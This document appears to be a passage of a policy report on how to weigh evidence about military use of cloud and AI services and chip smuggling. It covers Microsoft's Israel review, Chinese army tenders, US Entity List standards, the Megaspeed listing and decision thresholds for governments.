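In December 2025 the campaign group Eko complained about Microsoft to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the company's lead privacy regulator in the EU. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft slapped with EU complaint over alleged storage of Israeli surveillance data* reports that the commission was assessing the complaint. According to The Irish Times (2025), the complaint included screenshots said to come from a Microsoft system and alleged that a data transfer had begun one day after the Guardian's story. Microsoft whistleblowers were ready to explain the documents to the regulator.

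A sudden transfer would be easy to check. Moving 11,500 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost 11 days, and a transfer of that size should stand out in a cloud company's traffic records. Those records could show how much data left, when, and from whose account. They would also test the leaked figure, which Microsoft has neither confirmed nor disputed in its statements. The transfer would not show what the files contained, because any army might move its data after a newspaper had published the location.

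In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, would be "stepping down", and praised the growth of the business under him (The National, 2026). The Israeli newspaper Globes gave a different account in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, reporting that he was leaving after investigators from headquarters had examined whether the subsidiary had been open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. It also reported that the inquiry had covered units other than Unit 8200, that several managers responsible for governance had left, and that Microsoft France was temporarily running the subsidiary.

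Globes relied on unnamed sources, including one it described as someone in the software market familiar with the affair. Microsoft declined to respond. The timing and the temporary move to French management make an ordinary departure less likely, but they don't show what the investigators found. It is unclear whether Microsoft dismissed him. Globes wrote in one place that he had left and in another referred to his "termination", while EFF, an American digital-rights group, referred to reports that Microsoft "had fired" him. EFF complained that the public shouldn't have to infer a connection between the departure and the investigation. It had joined Amnesty International and other groups in asking Microsoft to publish its findings.

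If Globes is right, the subsidiary's staff may have known things that never reached headquarters, which would help explain why the first review found nothing. That account would also suit headquarters, because it puts the blame on a local office. A review that relies on a company's own records can miss whatever employees didn't write down or weren't free to pass on.

### The final summary and what remains open

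Microsoft published its summary in June 2026, after Covington had finished its work. The factual findings were the same as in September. The company announced five changes, including stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. It will also review how it manages security clearances in some countries outside the United States. That may affect the evidence problem, because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may be legally unable to tell headquarters what a project is for. Microsoft did not say whether this had happened in Israel.

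The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that nobody had examined the contents of the military's files and that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft may no longer be able to examine the files. The company wrote that, according to press reports, the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

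Usage records could help show what Israel's defense ministry used Microsoft's AI services for, without anyone reading the ministry's files. If the ministry had paid to transcribe or translate millions of hours of Arabic speech, the bills would show the volume and perhaps the language. Microsoft has confirmed that the ministry used its AI services but has not published how much it used them or for what kind of data.

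Government budgets are another source, but they give little detail. In September 2026 Middle East Eye found a Microsoft contract in an annual budget report from Israel's finance ministry. The contract is worth about 464 million shekels and covers software licences until 2027, according to Madhyamam's Malayalam account, *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide*. The report does not list the software or the units that use it. Experts thought the contract might renew a three-year deal from 2021 worth $133 million. The budget is good evidence of the purchase because the buyer published it, but it contains no information about recorded calls, and a licence for desktop software would appear the same way.

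A similar case involving Amazon emerged in November 2026. The Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to use its facial-recognition service, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*. The department had told Amazon it wanted the service for a facial-recognition project. The Guardian could not establish whether related efforts in Gaza became operational. Amazon replied that it had no visibility into what its customers run and would not discuss the Israeli military without the customer's consent. Unlike Microsoft, Amazon has not announced a review, so the claims about the photographs have not been checked against its records.

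### What a Chinese army tender shows

Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies publish notices of some of their purchases. These notices are useful to researchers because buyers write them for possible sellers, not foreign analysts. But one purchase can produce several documents, each supporting a different claim.

| Document | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | The buyer wanted something and invited offers | Whether anybody made an acceptable offer |
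| Award notice or contract | A vendor agreed to supply it | Whether the vendor could obtain the goods, or supplied something else |
| Delivery or acceptance record | The buyer received the goods | Where they came from and how the buyer used them |

Treating tender notices as deliveries can inflate a count considerably. Suppose 100 tender notices name a certain chip, 70 of them lead to a contract, and vendors deliver the named chip in 80% of those contracts. The army would receive the chip in 56 cases. A buyer who gets no acceptable offer may also publish the same request again, so an analyst who doesn't remove duplicates could count one request twice.

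*Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence enterprises had published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, including GPUs, reconfigurable chips and chips built for one kind of task. American companies, including Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel, had designed nearly all of them.

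CSET concluded that the cases "prove" that the Chinese military gets US-designed chips through intermediaries. The contracts are strong evidence for the intermediaries, because the researchers could identify seven vendors. They are slightly weaker evidence that the chips arrived, because a contract shows only that the vendor promised to deliver them. CSET's summary variously describes the chips as orders, as contracts to buy and as "sold". For 2020 it is reasonable to infer delivery, because CSET judged that probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence under the rules of the time, so the vendors should have had little trouble buying them.

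The study can't show how many chips the army had. The 24 contracts are about one in every 2,750 records, and 97 chips would fill only a dozen eight-chip servers. CSET called its picture "a limited view". Nobody outside China knows what share of military purchases the published records cover, and an army has reason to keep its most sensitive purchases out of them. CSET also found that the military often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which buy American-designed chips themselves, so the military's contracts may not mention chips.

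### Reading tenders after the export controls

None of the seven vendors was on a US list of restricted buyers. CSET compared pursuing such vendors one by one to "whack-a-mole" and recommended controlling chips by their technical characteristics instead. The US government moved in that direction with its October 2022 rules on advanced chips, which changed what a tender can show.

A notice that names a banned Nvidia chip is now a possible lead to smuggling, whereas in 2020 it was mainly evidence of dependence on American designs. It is also weaker evidence of delivery, because a vendor may win the contract before finding the chips. The vendor may also offer old stock that entered China lawfully. Buyers who worry about foreign readers may leave out the name, so a fall in the number of notices naming Nvidia could mean that the army is buying fewer Nvidia chips or just describing them less openly.

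Tenders that name DeepSeek's models can't by themselves confirm US officials' allegation that DeepSeek helps China's military. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor can install a model on an army's computers without DeepSeek's involvement. A contract for such work would be good evidence that the army wanted the model, but not that DeepSeek had supplied the army or knew about the work. An army unit with its own engineers could also install the model without a tender, and the published records would not show it.

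Researchers also have to decide which buyers count as the army. CSET's sample avoided much of this problem because military units and defence enterprises published the records themselves, though a state-owned defence company may also make civilian goods. Universities are harder to classify. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS counted in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes may have been used for weapons research, medicine or teaching. Linking such a purchase to the army takes more specific evidence, such as a named military project, a delivery address on a base or a contract for the university to work for an army unit. Treating every university with some defence research as a military buyer would include many civilian laboratories, but researchers who count only army units will miss the work that the army gives to others.

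### Who can check

Microsoft took seven weeks to check the central claim about Dutch storage. It had the billing records, the emails and the staff, and it could turn the service off. Microsoft is an interested party, but its admission went against its interest, and journalists, employees and a European regulator could all press it for more information.

Nobody outside China can do the same for an army tender. Nvidia's records may end with a distributor or a server maker, the vendor in China has no reason to show its records to a foreign researcher, and only the buyer knows what the chips or models are for. An acceptance record listing serial numbers would be the most useful document, because anyone could use it to identify the hardware without the buyer's help, as reporters did for the rack in Shanghai.

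## How much evidence governments and international bodies need before they act

Governments often have to respond to a report before anyone has obtained the billing records or serial numbers that would settle it. How much evidence they need depends on what they plan to do. A US agency can blacklist a foreign company on evidence that would not convince a jury, and it can require licences for exports to a whole country without evidence about any particular buyer. No law states these standards as percentages, but comparing the harm of acting on a false report with the harm of not acting on a true one gives a rough idea of what the percentages should be.

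### Legal standards, from suspicion to proof

The Entity List names foreign parties that need a US licence to receive items under American export controls. BIS can add a company if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved, is involved, or poses "a significant risk" of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Officials therefore need specific facts, but they don't have to publish them or show that a violation occurred. The criterion dates from a 2008 rule. BIS (2008) had originally proposed to act on "a risk", so the present standard is slightly stricter.

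A company can pose a significant risk through no fault of its own, for example if its government persistently prevents US officials from checking where American goods went. BIS can also list an address without naming anyone there, and every company using the address then needs a licence.

A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, makes these decisions. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The company gets no hearing beforehand. It can ask for removal in writing, but the same committee decides the request, and its answer is the agency's final decision.

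In a smuggling trial, prosecutors have to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, including that the defendant acted wilfully, and the defence can challenge each witness and document. If prosecutors can show that a defendant's chips reached China but not that the defendant knew where they were going, the jury should acquit. The same facts could easily support a listing. An indictment needs only probable cause, so the charges against Super Micro's co-founder are still unproven.

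UN sanctions panels follow a 2006 report by a Security Council working group (S/2006/997). The report recommends verified documents and first-hand observation where possible. Panels that cannot inspect something themselves look for several independent sources. These methods are closer to professional advice than to binding law, because the Security Council's *Resolution 1732 (2006)* only "takes note with interest" of them and asks the Council's committees to do the same.

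PassBlue (2018), a news site that covers the UN, described periodic lapses in the methods and evidentiary standards of UN sanctions panels. The *Compendium* of a high-level review of UN sanctions reports that representatives of expert groups wanted clear, public methods, partly because governments would then be more willing to share information with them. Voluntary standards may help explain how the Libya panel could document some arms shipments in great detail and yet publish a sentence about autonomous drones without a specific source. Panels cannot punish anyone themselves. They report to the Security Council, whose members decide what to do.

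The EU's AI Act (Articles 90 to 93 and 101) generally requires more evidence for more intrusive steps. A panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. With or without an alert, the Commission can request documents from the developer. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can require the developer to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern".

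Before it fines a developer, the Commission must let the developer respond to its preliminary findings and must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, even if the original suspicion was wrong.

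| Action | What the decision-maker needs | When the accused can respond |
|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that there is at least a significant risk | Afterwards, in writing |
| Conviction for smuggling | Proof of every element beyond reasonable doubt | Throughout the trial |
| Finding by a UN panel | Verified documents or several independent sources, as a recommendation | Usually beforehand, by letter |
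| EU request for information | A stated purpose and legal basis | In the answer itself |
| EU fine | A finding of intentional or negligent breach | Before the decision |

### The listing of Megaspeed

On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They include Swiftdata, which is Megaspeed's parent, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that appears in Megaspeed's records as its largest customer. BIS also listed Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, the two subsidiaries that Nvidia's own sales ban may or may not have covered.

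When BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, it wrote that there was a "significant risk" of their being or becoming involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not find that diversion had occurred or identify any chips or sites (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). BIS also wrote that the US government had "determined" the companies to be acting contrary to American interests (The Straits Times, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). This is a stock phrase in these rules rather than a finding of guilt, and the regulation allows a listing on the basis of risk alone.

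The listing is also only weak evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. Commerce had been investigating since 2024 and had sent agents to the company in June 2025, but it did not list Megaspeed until hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned 11 days earlier. Pereira's *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* reports that by then Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days, and the Treasury Secretary had publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. Commerce may also have received new evidence. Suppose that, under this pressure, Commerce would have listed Megaspeed 90% of the time if it had diverted chips and 60% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 50% probability of diversion to 60%.

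Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" because Apex had "never diverted advanced computing chips" subject to US restrictions. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer BIS's claim, which was about a risk. Alibaba can hardly answer that claim, because BIS has not published the facts behind it. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports that it is unclear which findings led to the listing, and that Apex had provided Megaspeed with millions of dollars in capital. The Straits Times found that Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for contractual obligations. These ties could make officials suspicious, but a customer that pays large deposits in advance would also want security.

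MSFusion, another of the seven, had denied a week earlier that it had any equity links to Megaspeed, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. The article also quoted an analyst who complained that US restrictions increasingly depend on presumed risks rather than proven violations. The newspaper is partisan, but the analyst fairly describes what the regulation allows. The dispute is over whether presumed risk is a good enough reason to list a company, which depends on how much harm a listing does to an innocent one.

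Alibaba promised to "seek all legal avenues" and is already suing over a different blacklist, the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly aid China's military. In October 2026 a federal court suspended some of that list's restrictions but left Alibaba on it because it wanted to examine the Pentagon's evidence first, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026). Apex may have less success in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Entity List decisions from the law under which courts normally review government agencies. A challenge would probably have to rely on the constitution or on a claim that BIS exceeded its powers.

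### Whether the listing has practical effect

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. American export rules cover foreign-made goods only under certain conditions, and most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. When the Commerce Department blacklisted Chinese companies over AI chips in the past, it usually added a designation called Footnote 4, which extends the ban to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, but none of the seven companies received it.

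BIS rejected this reading. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made. BIS seems right about advanced chips, because a separate rule already covers them anywhere in the world if they depend on American technology. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November changes, confirms that BIS kept this worldwide scope. McGuire's point is stronger for other hardware. Tom's Hardware suggests Megaspeed may still be able to buy some lower-performance GPUs and networking chips made abroad.

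Megaspeed's listing mainly means that BIS now reviews its licence applications with a presumption of denial instead of case by case. Apex, as a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, already needed a licence for advanced chips, so its listing mainly extends that requirement to ordinary American goods and software.

The largest effect may come from Malaysia, whose trade ministry said it would advise data-centre operators not to provide the seven companies with space or services. Megaspeed might survive for a while without new chips, but not without data centres to run the ones it has. Unless the ministry has found evidence of violations that it lacked in 2025, it is reacting to the American listing, and its advice doesn't corroborate that listing.

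### Licences for whole countries

Four days before the Megaspeed announcement, BIS published a rule on remote access to advanced chips. One part requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. To impose this requirement, BIS needed only to judge that the countries presented an unacceptable risk of diversion, without evidence about any buyer.

Even a Malaysian university with no connection to China needs a licence. BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The university cannot change either. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. American ownership offers some reassurance because US courts can reach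 the owner, but it does not prove that the buyer is honest. The owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to smuggling chips.

The other part of the rule applies worldwide and does require some knowledge about the buyer. Suppliers need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Unemployment Labs estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Flash had needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells, which would have been well above the limit.

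"Knowledge" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of a violation if a foreign data centre won't or can't provide enough information about its customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats this more mildly, as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before proceeding. Either way, a refusal to answer counts against the data centre, although many honest data centres have promised their customers confidentiality.

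WilmerHale, a law firm, also doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose all of this. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to expand its authority that Congress has not passed. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, but the rule doesn't define "significant". Nvidia had lobbied against such a rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Customers could, for instance, turn to Chinese chips.

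### A rule for deciding when to act

Suppose that a government believes a report with probability p. If it acts and the report is false, it causes harm C. If it does nothing and the report is true, it fails to prevent harm B. Acting is better on average when the expected harm prevented is greater than the expected harm caused:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C ÷ (C + B)

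The table applies this to three kinds of action, with illustrative values. The last column shows the likelihood ratio needed to raise a reader's probability from 20% to the threshold.

| Action | C | B | Act above | Evidence needed from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 1 | 20 | 5% | None |
| Blacklisting | 30 | 70 | 30% | 1.7 |
| Heavy penalty | 80 | 20 | 80% | 16 |

A request for information creates some paperwork for an innocent company, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify one. Blacklisting can ruin a company, but it can also stop future shipments. A heavy penalty does still more damage and usually prevents less, because the chips have already gone. In the first section's example, a newspaper article with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised the probability to 50%, enough for a blacklisting but not for a penalty. A second, independent article raised it to 80%, just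 reaching the threshold for a penalty.

Criminal law is stricter still. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means C is ten times B, the threshold is 91%.

The same arithmetic can justify a licence requirement for a whole country. Suppose that 100 companies in the five countries want advanced chips and that five of them would divert them. A randomly chosen company has only a 5% chance of being a diverter, which is far too low to justify blacklisting it. But applying for a licence may harm an innocent company by only 2, compared with 30 for blacklisting. The requirement would then do 190 of harm to the 95 innocent companies, and stopping all five diverters would prevent 350. If delays raised the harm to more than about 3.7 per innocent company, or if officials caught only half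 of the diverters, the requirement would do more harm than good.

### Where the rule can go wrong

The threshold depends on values that are guesses. It rises from 30% to 46% if blacklisting does twice as much harm to an innocent company as assumed, and falls to 18% if blacklisting prevents twice as much harm as assumed. An agency that wants to act can therefore nearly always find values that support acting.

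The values also depend on disputed facts. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so the listing may prevent only a tenth of the harm that a first ban would have prevented. B would then be 7, and the threshold would be 81%. The harm to an innocent Megaspeed would probably be smaller too, but not by as much, because lenders and landlords react to a blacklisting even if it has little legal effect. If C fell to 10, the threshold would still be 59%. If McGuire is right about Footnote 4, the government therefore has reason to demand more evidence before listing a company this way, or to design a listing that works.

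Secret evidence makes the probability less reliable, because the accused might have an innocent explanation that officials haven't thought of. Suppose officials have files on 100 companies, each with a 40% probability of diversion. Blacklisting all of them would prevent 2,800 units of harm and cause 1,800, a net gain of 1,000. If a hearing allowed 40 of the 60 innocent companies to clear themselves and four of the 40 diverters to escape, the net gain would rise to 1,920. Officials have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting an informant or a criminal investigation, but they could give the company a summary or let an independent reviewer see the file. The UN created an independent ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from a sanctions list, but PassBlue reported in March 2018 that the office had been vacant since the previous August.

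If a government is known to act on weak evidence, adversaries can plant false reports. A commercial rival might want a competitor blacklisted, and a foreign state might want to disrupt American alliances. Suppose that planted stories raise the chance of a false report from 10% to 25%, while a true purchase still produces a report 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.6, and a report raises the probability of a purchase from 20% to only 29%, just below the blacklisting threshold. Because the threshold for information requests is low, planted stories can also make an agency with few staff spend all its time on false leads. Officials should ask where a report came from and who benefits from it, and give little weight to one they cannot trace.

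The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. At a probability of 40%, blacklisting has an expected net gain of 10 (0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 30). If an inspection could settle the question first, the government would blacklist only guilty companies, and the expected gain would be 28, less whatever was lost by waiting. Waiting would be better unless it lost more than 64% of that gain. This favours a quick inspection but not an open-ended one. After agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, Commerce took 17 months to list it, and the company's $787 million of GB300 imports arrived in that time.

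A temporary measure can reduce the harm from waiting for more evidence. BIS can notify a supplier that it needs a licence for specified shipments if there is an unacceptable risk that the buyer is acting for a listed company. This does much less damage than a public listing and is easier to reverse, though the buyer may never learn why its order stopped.

### Access in place of inference

Better access to chips, buildings, records and people would reduce the need for these guesses.

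In one common proposal for checking a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. China's nearest province is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server that quickly cannot be in China.

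The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would authorise the Commerce Secretary to verify the location and ownership of exported chips, according to *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026). Kozlowskyj writes that Congress "approved" the bill on 26 March 2026, but this only sent it to a vote of the full House. Pereira reported in November that bipartisan export-control bills were heading for inclusion in the year-end defence legislation, without naming them. There is no sign that the Chip Security Act had become law by early December. Nvidia's promise to require overseas buyers to use tracking software may achieve some of the bill's aims sooner. The Tech Portal mentions reports that the US government had hidden trackers in some shipments.

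Kozlowskyj expects the industry to object to the cost and complexity. Foreign buyers may also see a location function as a back door, and the flaw Lava found in Nvidia's monitoring software shows that extra software can introduce weaknesses. A fast reply rules out a distant location, but a slow one may only mean a congested network. Near the Chinese border in northern Vietnam, a delay of a millisecond or two could hide which side a chip is on. A location check also would not identify the chip's user, so it would miss a customer in Shenzhen renting the chip remotely. Chips already in China would be outside the system unless their owners agreed to join.

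Inspectors can detect a large shortfall without counting every chip. If Megaspeed gave them a full list of serial numbers with locations, and 50,000 of its 136,000 chips were missing, a check of ten chips chosen at random from the list would find at least one missing about 99% of the time. Inspectors would have to read each serial number from the working chip, because the Super Micro case involved alleged replicas.

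The main objection to inspections is that they need the host country's permission, so American officials cannot simply enter a Malaysian data centre. Inspections inside China are unlikely to be reliable. BIS can blacklist a company that obstructs a check, but this puts pressure on firms for refusals by their governments. Data centres also have confidentiality obligations to other tenants, and an inspection shows only where the chips were that day.

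The EU already expects developers to notify the Commission about very large training runs, and the new American rule requires monthly reports on exempt shipments to the five countries. These reports give regulators specific claims to check against sales records, electricity use and satellite images. They also make false reporting easier to punish, since prosecutors may find it simpler to prove that a company filed a false number than where its chips went.

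The information still comes from the companies, however, and the least honest ones are the least likely to report accurately. Developers worry that the figures would reveal trade secrets to competitors. If regulators keep the figures confidential for that reason, journalists and researchers cannot use them to check anything. Reporting also costs small companies relatively more than large ones, which is an argument for requiring it only above a high threshold.

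Insiders can reveal information that outsiders cannot see, such as how long a developer trained a model or, as in the Microsoft case, what an army used a cloud service for. Laws that forbid employers to punish staff for reporting to a regulator would make it safer for insiders to disclose this information.

Employers object that staff could expose customers' private data or legitimate military secrets, and that a disgruntled employee might exaggerate. A reward would encourage both useful and false reports. Anonymity makes it hard to tell whether several insiders are independent sources. An American or European law does little to protect an employee in China, who may face prosecution at home. Requesting records requires little evidence, so a regulator can limit most of these risks by using an insider's account only as grounds for requesting the records it describes, then basing any penalty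 on those records.
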